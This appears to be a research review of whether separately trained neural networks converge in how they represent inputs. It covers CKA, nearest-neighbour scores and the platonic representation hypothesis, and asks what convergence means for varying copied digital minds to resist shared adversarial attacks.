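# Do separately trained neural networks converge, and does that limit how different copied digital minds can be made?

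## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It might be an AI system or an emulation of a particular human brain, which engineers would make by scanning the brain and running a model of its connections on a computer. Software can be copied exactly and cheaply, so a society with one digital mind could soon have a million copies of it. The copies would share all of the original's skills and flaws. Anyone who found an input that deceived or disabled one copy could use it on the rest.

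One possible remedy is to give each copy different further training, so that whatever causes one to fail doesn't cause all of them to fail. How well this works depends on how different the copies become, and research on artificial neural networks gives some reason to doubt that they would differ much. Networks trained separately, from unrelated starting points, often end up organising what they have learned in similar ways, so varied training of copies might also produce similar minds.

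### Populations of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a society of brain emulations, or "ems". All the copies of one human form a clan, and Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Employers train one em and then copy it many times, because that is cheaper than training each worker. Ems fear mind theft, in which a thief runs a stolen copy and can enslave it, torture it or extract its secrets. Each copy starts with the same memories and habits and then diverges through its own experience. Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks, so most of the differences between clan members would come from experience.

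*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) treats sameness among copies as mostly an asset. A government could staff its army and police with billions of copies of one trusted saved mind, and replace each with a fresh copy before its values had time to drift. The paper also describes deliberate variation, in which an experimenter gives thousands or millions of copies different educations. The best performers become the template for the next generation and the rest are deleted, so the variety lasts only as long as the experiment. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) is mainly about the moral claims of such minds, but it also describes an economic reason for owners to erase obsolete minds often and install copies of the newest edition, which would remove any differences the old copies had built up.

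Bostrom and Shulman (2023) describe the danger most directly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of theses. They write that exact copies would let experimenters find psychological vulnerabilities and "perfect attacks which could then be applied to an entire copy clan". The method is close to the one Shulman recommended in 2010 for establishing a mind's loyalty, which was to copy the mind, put the copies through staged situations and watch the software from inside. A thief with one stolen copy could do the same. Bostrom and Shulman suggest several safeguards, including stricter standards of consent, better cybersecurity and having earlier saved states of a mind review later changes to it, but they don't list making the copies different.

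### The proposal to vary the copies

That idea comes from computer security. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) describes diversity as one of the oldest defences against systemic failure: genetic variety protects a population from a virus, while a single exploit can disable a whole network of computers running identical software. A monoculture can collapse even if every member is strong, because they all share the same weak point.

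Engineers have tried the defence on neural networks for some years. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes that a deployed vision system generate its own new models on the spot, so that attackers face a changing set. *Resilience from Diversity* (2021) trains a population of networks while forcing their internal settings to stay different. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) is the closest design to varying a copied mind. It makes several copies of one trained network, adds random noise to each and retrains it. Its designers found that retraining all the copies on the original data leaves them too similar to the original network. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests designing for diversity among AI agents that trade and bargain with one another, since such agents seem to have less natural variety than people do.

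Recent work on language models has made the defence look harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied AI agents in financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company. The study leaves open whether the pattern holds outside finance. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested two obvious ways to stop agents in a group from growing alike, using different random seeds and mixing different models, and found no noticeable benefit from either. Those agents were working together, though, so some of their similarity may have come from contact with each other rather than from training.

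Sameness can also help with defence. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, an essay about biological clones, observes that a clan would know its own weaknesses in advance, so it would watch from birth for problems such as a tendency to coeliac disease. Similarly, the people maintaining a digital clan could find a flaw in one copy and fix it in all of them, provided they found it before an attacker did.

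### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large calculation made up of many small, similar steps called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a separate number called a weight, adds up the results, and usually adjusts the sum by a simple rule, such as turning negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes in the activations of the one before. When a photograph or a sentence goes in, every layer produces a list of activations, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer.

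To train a network from scratch, engineers start with random weights, then repeatedly run examples through the network, measure the error and slightly adjust every weight in the direction that reduces it. A random seed is a number that fixes the computer's random choices, including the starting weights, so changing the seed gives a different start. Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained network on new examples, and usually takes far less work than training from scratch.

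Comparing two networks is awkward because they can produce the same output from different internal activations. For example, a network with two neurons might take a pair of numbers, *a* and *b*, and compute *h*₁ = *a* + *b* and *h*₂ = *a* − *b*, with no nonlinear function applied. Its output is 2*h*₁ + *h*₂, or 3*a* + *b*. Swapping the two neurons along with their output weights leaves that output unchanged. So does rotating the activations, which replaces them with 0.6*h*₁ − 0.8*h*₂ and 0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂, as long as the output weights are rotated by the same angle.

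| Version | First neuron | Second neuron | Output weights | Activations for (3, 1) | Activations for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *a* + *b* | *a* − *b* | 2 and 1 | (4, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Swapped | *a* − *b* | *a* + *b* | 1 and 2 | (2, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Rotated | −0.2*a* + 1.4*b* | 1.4*a* + 0.2*b* | 0.4 and 2.2 | (0.8, 4.4) | (1.2, 1.6) |

All three versions give the same output for every input, including 10 for (3, 1) and 4 for (1, 1). No neuron in the rotated version matches a neuron in the original, but the activations for these two inputs are the same distance apart in all three versions, √8 (about 2.83), because a rotation moves all the points together.

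Swapping neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what an ordinary network does, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings that behave identically. Rotating the weights that feed a layer generally does change what the network does, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sum of inputs. Rotating the activations after that function is harmless as long as the next layer reverses the rotation.

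### Three ways for networks to be the same

Two networks can have the same weights, the same arrangement of inputs, or the same outputs. If they share a design, having the same weights guarantees the other two. The reverse is not true, since the three networks in the table have the same arrangement of inputs and the same outputs but different weights.

"Arrangement" needs an exact meaning. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) treats a representation as a function *f* that assigns a list of numbers to each input. Each pair of inputs then has an inner product, K(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩, found by multiplying the matching entries of their two lists and adding the results. For the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 1), the inner product is 4 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 8 in the original network, and it is also 8 in the swapped and rotated ones. The full table of these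 products, called a kernel, records which inputs a network places near each other and which far apart. Researchers compare two networks by scoring how closely their kernels agree. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

Networks can share an arrangement and still produce different outputs. If the original two neurons stay the same and the output weights change from 2 and 1 to 0 and 1, the neurons' activations don't change. But the network now computes *a* − *b* and outputs 2 instead of 10.

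Two networks can also give the same answer to every input but arrange the inputs differently. Multiplying the second neuron's activation by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves the output at 3*a* + *b*. In the original network, the activations for the input (1, 1) are at a distance of 2 from those for (2, 0) and 4 from those for (3, 3). In the altered network the distances are 20 and 4, so the nearest neighbour of (1, 1) is now (3, 3). This example doesn't show how often trained networks differ in this way, and Huh and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Balestriero and Baraniuk that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activations.

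### Attacks, and two kinds of relatives

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define it using an input, a limit on how it may be changed, and a set of safe outputs. An attack succeeds if some permitted change moves the output outside that set. For a picture, the limit can restrict how much any one pixel may change. For text, it can restrict how many tokens, the word fragments that language models read, an attacker may insert, delete or replace.

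The toy network has adversarial examples too. Suppose that an output above 9.5 means "yes". The input (3, 1) scores 10, but lowering *a* by 0.2 drops the score to 9.4 and flips the answer. The answer also flips in the swapped, rotated and stretched versions, because they all compute the same thing. Now suppose that the network that shares the original's neurons but outputs *a* − *b* answers "yes" above 1. The same change moves its score from 2 to 1.8, so its answer stays "yes". Two networks can therefore arrange inputs identically without sharing a weakness, at least in networks this small. Trained networks may behave differently, and only experiments can show whether they do.

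Independently trained networks start from different random weights, whether or not they share training data and design. Sibling networks start from the same trained weights and then receive different further training. Copied digital minds would be siblings. Much of the research on convergence compares independently trained networks, so applying it to copies requires further argument.

Writers on AI risk usually assume that groups of closely related AI systems are more dangerous than groups of less related ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) rates the danger highest when every agent is an instance of the same base model, because one hostile prompt could then make all of them fail. It adds that different base models still tend to share designs, data and training methods. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects a small number of similar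 models to power many of the agents people use, so closely related agents would be the norm well before anyone emulates a brain.

### The argument

The case against relying on varied training can now be put in steps.

1. Separately trained networks come to represent things alike.
2. Networks that represent things alike can be exploited alike.
3. Copies with varied training histories are at least as alike as separately trained networks.

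Copied minds with different histories still have shared exploitable structure, meaning features common to many of them that let an attack developed on one work on others.

"Alike" in premise 1 refers to how networks arrange their inputs, so the relevant evidence comes from comparing kernels across networks with different seeds, data and designs. Researchers have also joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another to see whether the hybrid works, and theorists have studied the conditions under which training has only one possible solution. The strongest version of the premise is the platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that networks trained on different data and goals are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Human brains provide another test, since each learns from its own experience.

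Premise 2 is about attack transfer, the success of an attack on a network other than the one the attacker built it for. A defender needs to know more than whether attacks transfer from one network to another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count the fewest distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of a pool, then divide by the pool's size to get a score. For example, with a pool of 20 minds and a target of 85 per cent, the attacker must compromise 17. If all 20 are identical and vulnerable, one attack is enough and the score is 0.05. If each attack works on only one mind, the attacker needs 17 attacks and the score is 0.85. In a small trial on networks that read handwritten digits, they compared a pool whose networks differed only in their random starts with pools that also varied in training and, in one case, in design. The pool with varied designs took substantially more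 attacks to compromise. This is evidence that networks can share vulnerabilities to different degrees, though these networks are vastly simpler than any mind.

Premise 3 can fail, even though siblings begin identical and strangers do not, if further training pulls siblings further apart than separate training would have left them. The relevant evidence is how far fine-tuned copies move from their common origin, whether attacks on the original still work on them, and what happens when engineers deliberately train for difference. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is. More training also does not always increase variety. After Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 of their varied digit readers further on one teacher network's answers,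 an attacker needed markedly fewer distinct attacks to compromise 85 per cent of the pool, although the individual networks were hardly any easier to fool than before.

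## Similarity scores for networks trained on the same kind of data

The argument's first premise is that separately trained networks come to represent things in similar ways. The simplest test compares networks that differ only in their random seeds, with the same design and training data. Since 2015, researchers running versions of this test have reported everything from near-perfect matches to very little overlap, largely because they defined similarity differently.

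### Matching neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers with the same design but different random seeds. All four were between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers recorded how every neuron responded to a set of test photographs. For each neuron in one network, they looked for the neuron in a second network whose responses rose and fell most closely with its own.

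The correlation was close to 1 for the best pairs, meaning the two neurons did nearly the same job, and about 0.3 for the worst. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared a core of features and that each also had rarer features of its own. The average match was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Some matches became much worse when no two neurons could share a partner, possibly because networks divide up a job differently. If one network uses six neurons to describe faces and the other uses five, one of the six has no counterpart, even though both describe faces equally well.

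That explanation suggests comparing groups of neurons instead. In the toy network from the previous section, no neuron in the rotated version matches one in the original, but the two rotated neurons together carry the same information as the original two. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) count two groups as matching if weighted sums of each group's activations can reproduce every neuron in the other, within a set margin of error. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers, removes any that the other layer's remaining neurons can't reproduce, and repeats until every neuron left can be reproduced.

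They found less similarity than researchers generally expected. Almost all the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, had very little in common across seeds. But the test is strict. Neurons just outside the margin don't count at all, and neurons with weak activations count as much as those with strong ones.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) used a more permissive measure in *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond*. They trained a small extra network, which could use nonlinear steps, to predict one network's activations from another's, and treated whatever it couldn't predict as unshared. In one comparison, the weaker network was 57 per cent accurate at telling bird species apart and the stronger one, which had a different design, was 73 per cent accurate. The weaker network mostly encoded the birds' heads and missed some patterns on their bodies. The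 features unique to the weaker network looked mostly like noise. In general, the features that two networks shared were more reliable for the task, which suggests that networks overlap most in what they have learned well.

### Centred kernel alignment

Most later studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). It compares how two networks arrange the same inputs overall, so researchers don't need to pair up neurons.

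Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for the second network. The two can have different numbers of neurons. Subtract each column's average from its entries, so that every column is centred on zero. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The table YᵀX has one entry for every pair of neurons, one from each network. Each entry is the sum, over all inputs, of the product of the two neurons' activations. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two networks' kernels, the tables of inner products from the previous section. CKA therefore measures how well the two kernels align, on a scale from 0 to 1.

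Suppose a network's activations for four inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The columns already average zero. XᵀX has 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √8, or about 2.83. The table compares this network with three others.

| Second network | Activations for the four inputs | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) | 1 |
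| First coordinate only | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| Second coordinate multiplied by ten | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 10), (0, −10) | 0.71 |

For the network that keeps only the first coordinate, YᵀX is (2, 0), its squared norm is 4, and YᵀY is 2. The score is 4 / (2.83 × 2), or about 0.71. This network gives the third and fourth inputs the same activation, so it loses the distinction between them.

The network with the enlarged second coordinate also scores 0.71, but it has lost no information. Like the stretched toy network, it can still give the original's output for every input. So the score alone doesn't show whether a network can no longer detect some feature of its input or works identically to the original.

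CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale but reacts to uneven stretching. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, describes the dispute behind that choice. Maithra Raghu and colleagues had argued that a measure should ignore any reversible linear change, including stretching, because the next layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, such a measure can rate completely different representations as equivalent. They added that stretching a representation affects how a network trains, so it is a real difference between networks.

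Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds, which some other measures fail to do. They also found that wider networks, which have more neurons in each layer, were more similar to each other. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) repeated the layer test on five networks and found that each layer in one network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another.

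This shows that networks of one design process images in a similar order, but it leaves room for large differences within each layer. In *Individual Differences Among Deep Neural Network Models* (2020), Johannes Mehrer and colleagues found that networks that differed only in their starting weights, and classified images about equally well, had substantially different representations in their middle and later layers. These results are compatible because finding the corresponding layer in another network only requires it to match better than the other layers do.

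### What the scores leave out

In the four-input example, both coordinates had the same spread. If the original network's first coordinate is instead ten times larger, the inputs sit at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Deleting the second coordinate still makes the last two inputs indistinguishable, but the CKA score against the original is now 0.99995. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so removing a direction in which they vary little can leave the score almost unchanged.

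In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More* (2024), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute both simple and complex features of their inputs. The simple features accounted for much more of the variation in activations, even when the networks computed both kinds equally well. Two networks could therefore get a high similarity score because they agree on simple features, even if they handle complex ones differently. They could also get a low score despite computing the same features, since the share of variation each feature accounts for can differ between networks.

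Using too few test inputs can also inflate the score. If a layer has far more neurons than there are inputs, even random activations will put all the inputs at about the same distance from each other. Two random networks will then have nearly identical kernels, and their CKA will approach 1. Klabunde and colleagues point to a corrected estimator for such cases, and some recent studies subtract the agreement expected by chance.

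In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021), Frances Ding and colleagues proposed that a good similarity measure should react to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignore changes that don't. They found weaknesses in every measure they tried. Klabunde and colleagues think the link between representations and behaviour runs mainly in one direction. If two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the whole difference comes from the final step. But networks that behave alike may still represent things differently. Behaviour that matches on easy inputs may also diverge on unusual ones, which matters for security because attackers look for unusual inputs.

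### Scores for untrained networks

A high score is evidence of shared learning only if networks that have learned nothing score lower, and Cui and colleagues found that they may not. They made two scrambled versions of a trained image network by adding random noise to every weight. On 20 images, the scrambled networks' first layers had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for the trained network and a fine-tuned version of it, which did share learning.

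The images themselves cause this, because two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. The kernels therefore resemble each other whether or not the networks have learned anything. Cui and colleagues corrected for this by making a kernel from the raw pixels and subtracting the best-fitting multiple of it from each network's kernel. The scrambled pair's score dropped to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as one would expect.

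They then compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and counted how many of the 50 pairs scored clearly higher than scrambled networks do. After the correction, all 50 pairs did in the first four of the networks' eight blocks of layers. Almost none did in the last four, with or without the correction. The early layers had therefore learned something in common from different pictures, and the later layers may have too, though these scores couldn't show it.

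For language models, training can lower the score. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for untrained models with random weights. Untrained models also agreed more on which problems they placed closest together, matching on 59.2 per cent of nearest neighbours, compared with 43.5 per cent for trained models.

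All 14 models are transformers, the standard design for language models, in which each position in a text draws information from earlier positions. Usama and Chang conclude that this shared design makes the models alike from the start, and that training makes them less alike as each develops its own specialised circuits. Shared inputs probably also add to the similarity, as they did with images.

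The control shows that a raw CKA of 0.8 or 0.9 between trained models doesn't prove they learned the same things, though they may still have learned some things in common. Training could replace the similarity that comes from shared design with a smaller amount of learned similarity, and a single score can't separate the two. But premise 1 depends on similarity that survives differences in training, and much of the similarity in these scores didn't come from training. Whether similarity comes from design or training may matter less for copied minds, since every copy would have the same design however its owners trained it.

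### Similar encoding, different reasoning

Usama and Chang also asked whether models with similar representations solve problems in similar ways. They sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models got them right. The average CKA was 0.897 on the hardest problems, which no more than four models solved, and 0.830 on the easiest, which at least ten solved. The difference was about the same when they added two models with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters.

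This fits poorly with the idea that models converge because they are getting closer to the truth, which would predict the most agreement where they succeed. Mathematics did follow that prediction, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones, while questions about science or common sense can be answered correctly in many ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs a separate test.

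They also suggest a reason why hard problems make models look alike. A transformer can focus its attention on a few words or spread it thinly over all of them. In the six models they checked, attention was spread more thinly on harder problems, which could reduce the differences between models. The evidence is only a correlation, with a magnitude between 0.41 and 0.48.

Two models' representations were also no more similar when the models gave the same answer. Their CKA averaged 0.906 when the answers matched and 0.951 when they differed. Both figures come from middle layers, so they aren't comparable with the overall average of 0.612.

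The models seemed to diverge late in their processing. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict from the activations, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.40 for 89 of the 91 pairs of models. The same study also reports an average of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274 figure, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Some of the late divergence may come from differences in the models' vocabularies and in how they phrase answers.

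A further experiment found that the models shared a little information about their own chances of success but hardly used it. The researchers trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions in the activations that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of the models' answers, or 5.5 per cent in a test on more problems.

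If these results hold up, they weaken the step from premise 1 to premise 2. An attack that interferes with how models read an input might work on many of them, because they read inputs in similar ways. An attack that exploits a particular line of reasoning would have fewer shared features to exploit, because the models' reasoning is less alike. However, Usama and Chang didn't test any attacks, and they warn that convergence may reflect shared ways of failing.

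### Shared and private features in 162 vision models

A single score for a whole layer doesn't show which features two networks share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, separated the features and scored each one. They ran 22,248 photographs, covering 1,854 kinds of object, through 162 vision models and recorded the activations in each model's second-to-last layer. They used these activations to tabulate how similar each pair of photographs was in each model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

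The researchers then broke each table S into 50 dimensions by looking for a table W, with a row for each photograph and 50 columns with no negative numbers, such that WWᵀ came as close as possible to S. Each column is one dimension, and its entries give the strength of that dimension in each photograph. For example, one dimension might be strong in pictures of animals, and another in pictures with a certain texture. Two photographs come out as similar if the same dimensions are strong in both.

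The researchers could compare the models' dimensions directly because they all refer to the same photographs. For every two models, they matched the dimensions one to one and measured how closely each matched pair agreed. They then averaged each dimension's agreement over all the other models, and corrected for the agreement that would remain if they shuffled the photographs. The resulting universality score is near 0 for a dimension that other models share only by chance and near 1 for one that they all have.

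The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. The highest score possible in practice was about 0.84, because repeating the analysis on the same model didn't give exactly the same dimensions each time. Even the most universal dimension was therefore far from appearing in every model. Eighty per cent of the models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of the scores and one in the bottom quarter.

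To work out what a dimension represented, people looked at the 64 photographs in which it was strongest. They saw no common theme for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Most of the highly universal dimensions grouped photographs by the kind of object in them. The model-specific dimensions that people could interpret tended to follow visual properties such as colour or texture.

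The researchers removed dimensions one at a time to measure how much of a model's similarity table each accounted for. Dimensions that hardly any other model had were about as important to a model's arrangement of the photographs as those that many models had. Two models can classify the same things as animals and still differ in much of the rest of their structure.

Mahner and colleagues then tested what makes a model's dimensions more universal, by comparing models that differed in one respect and were otherwise as alike as possible:

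| What varied | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 64 models trained on the same labelled photographs | No significant effect |
| Amount of training data | 6 models trained on a standard set and 6 on a larger one | No effect |
| Source of training data | 7 models trained on different web collections | Scores varied less than in a random group of seven |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 models of one design | No significant effect after correction for multiple tests |
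| Visual task | 25 models with one design and one set of images | Clear effect, with object and scene recognition highest |

Neither accuracy nor size predicted universality. The researchers conclude that no single choice of design, data or objective accounts for it. This fairly summarizes the results for models with broad training, but the comparisons are weaker evidence that such choices don't matter at all, because some groups were small. Among the ten models that learned without labels, the difference between two families of methods was large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

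Narrow training lowered universality. The 25 models trained on different visual tasks all had low scores, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. Those trained to remove noise from images scored lowest. In a separate comparison of four models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. Making networks different may therefore require restricting what they learn, which could be a serious drawback if the aim is a population of generally capable minds.

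Untrained networks scored close to zero on universality, whereas untrained language models scored higher than trained ones on CKA. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Usama and Chang compared untrained models with each other, while the universality score measures how often a dimension recurs across a set made up almost entirely of trained models. Random networks may resemble one another and still lack the object categories that trained networks share. The universality result is better evidence of learned convergence than a high CKA, although it covers only pictures of everyday objects and models that people built for useful tasks.

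Mahner and colleagues suspect that the shared dimensions come from the visual world itself. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of neurons in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects (correlation 0.74) and which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). Retraining can make a network more like the others as well as less like them. Of nine models that had received extra training to match human judgements of similarity, eight became more universal.

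## Agreement between vision and language models: the platonic representation hypothesis and its re-tests

Two vision models may resemble each other only because they learned from similar pictures. A language model trained only on text and a vision model trained only on images share no training data. If they still represent the same things as similar, the most likely explanation is that the text and images describe the same world. This comparison is the main test of the platonic representation hypothesis, the strongest version of premise 1.

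Huh and colleagues hypothesize that neural networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" (modalities are kinds of data, such as images, text or sound) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They use "statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of how probable events in the world are, including which events tend to occur together. The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. Phillip Isola, the study's senior researcher, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". He and his colleagues attribute the convergence to larger networks, more varied tasks and a tendency of training to settle on simple solutions.

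According to the platonic representation hypothesis, networks not only grow alike but do so by modelling reality better. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores can't establish that the networks model reality better. The same pattern of activations may appear when a network processes a picture of a dog and a picture of a badly lit horse, and correlation alone doesn't settle which one the pattern represents. This objection matters less for copied minds, because an attacker benefits if many minds encode things alike, whether or not they encode them correctly.

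### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured agreement with the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, they listed the *k* other inputs that each network placed closest to it, and counted the share that appeared on both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs:

score = average over *i* of |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*

N_A(*i*) is the list for input *i* in network A, and N_B(*i*) is the list in network B. When one network takes images and the other takes text, each input is a captioned picture. The vision model processes the picture and the language model processes the caption.

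Here is an invented example with six captioned pictures and *k* = 2.

| Picture | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, bicycle | 0.5 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, bicycle | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Bicycle | car, lorry | car, cat | 0.5 |
| Car | lorry, bicycle | lorry, bicycle | 1 |
| Lorry | car, bicycle | car, bicycle | 1 |

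The vision model groups the cat and dog with the wolf, which looks like them. The language model puts them closer to the bicycle, perhaps because all three turn up in captions about homes. The score is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75. Two networks with nothing in common would still score 0.4 on average, because each list contains two of only five possible neighbours. The chance level is *k* / (*n* − 1) for *n* inputs and *k* neighbours per list. With 1,024 inputs and *k* = 10, it is about 0.01.

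The score ignores how far away the neighbours are and everything outside the lists. Huh and colleagues prefer it to CKA, which also depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They report that CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. Because the trend is clear on one reasonable measure and faint on another, it needs more checking than if it appeared on both.

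### The two original experiments

The first experiment compared 78 vision models with various designs, training data and training goals. Huh and colleagues tested each model on 19 visual tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and scored the agreement within each group on 1,000 photographs of places, with *k* = 10. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another, while the weak ones varied widely.

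Weak models may have differed from each other partly because they were trained on different images, and not only because they were less competent. Forty-nine of the 78 models were small networks of a single design, each trained on a different collection of images, and some of those collections were synthetic. Among Mahner and colleagues' 162 vision models, a model's accuracy didn't predict how widely other models shared its features.

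In the second experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare three families of language models with five kinds of vision model. They scored every layer of each language model against every layer of each vision model and kept the highest result. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

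However, the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the best-matched models shared about 1.6 of every ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models. More detailed captions raised the agreement, so part of the gap comes from what captions leave out. CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, matched the language models better than the other vision models, but lost some of that agreement after further training to classify images.

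### Scores that rise with size alone

Larger networks tend to have wider layers and more of them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that both can raise the similarity score between two networks that have nothing in common.

Width matters because wide layers raise CKA by chance when there are few inputs, as the previous section explained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average size of the effect when the inputs are randomly paired:

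expected CKA = √(*d*_A × *d*_B) / (*n* − 1)

Here *d*_A and *d*_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions in which their activations vary strongly. With 1,024 inputs, two layers of effective dimension 50 would score about 0.05 by chance, and two of effective dimension 500 would score about 0.49.

Deeper models can score higher by chance because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. A 24-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 768 possible pairs, while two 12-layer models have 144. If all the scores were due to chance, the highest of 768 would usually be higher than the highest of 144.

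Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by comparing each score with what the same procedure produces on mismatched data:

1. Compute the real score, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, and use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled data and record the highest score.
4. Do this 200 times, then set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed.
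5. Report (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), where *s* is the real score, or zero if *s* is below τ.

Suppose two small models score 0.40 and their threshold is 0.20. Their corrected score is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.25. Two larger models score 0.50, but their threshold is 0.40, so their corrected score is (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.17. The larger models therefore look more alike than the small ones before the correction but less alike after it.

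On random data with no shared signal, uncorrected scores rose with width and depth, while corrected scores stayed at zero. The researchers also applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85, as one might expect, since the chance level *k* / (*n* − 1) doesn't depend on width.

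A further test found no agreement on the exact distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on one overall geometry. They found the same pattern between language models and large video models.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why this might happen. In their account, a model represents an object as a weighted sum of its attributes, so a wolf might be "animal" plus "furry" plus "wild". Good models assign an object the same attributes but weight them differently. Objects that share many attributes are therefore close together in every model, but the exact distances vary.

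### Whether the correction removes a real trend

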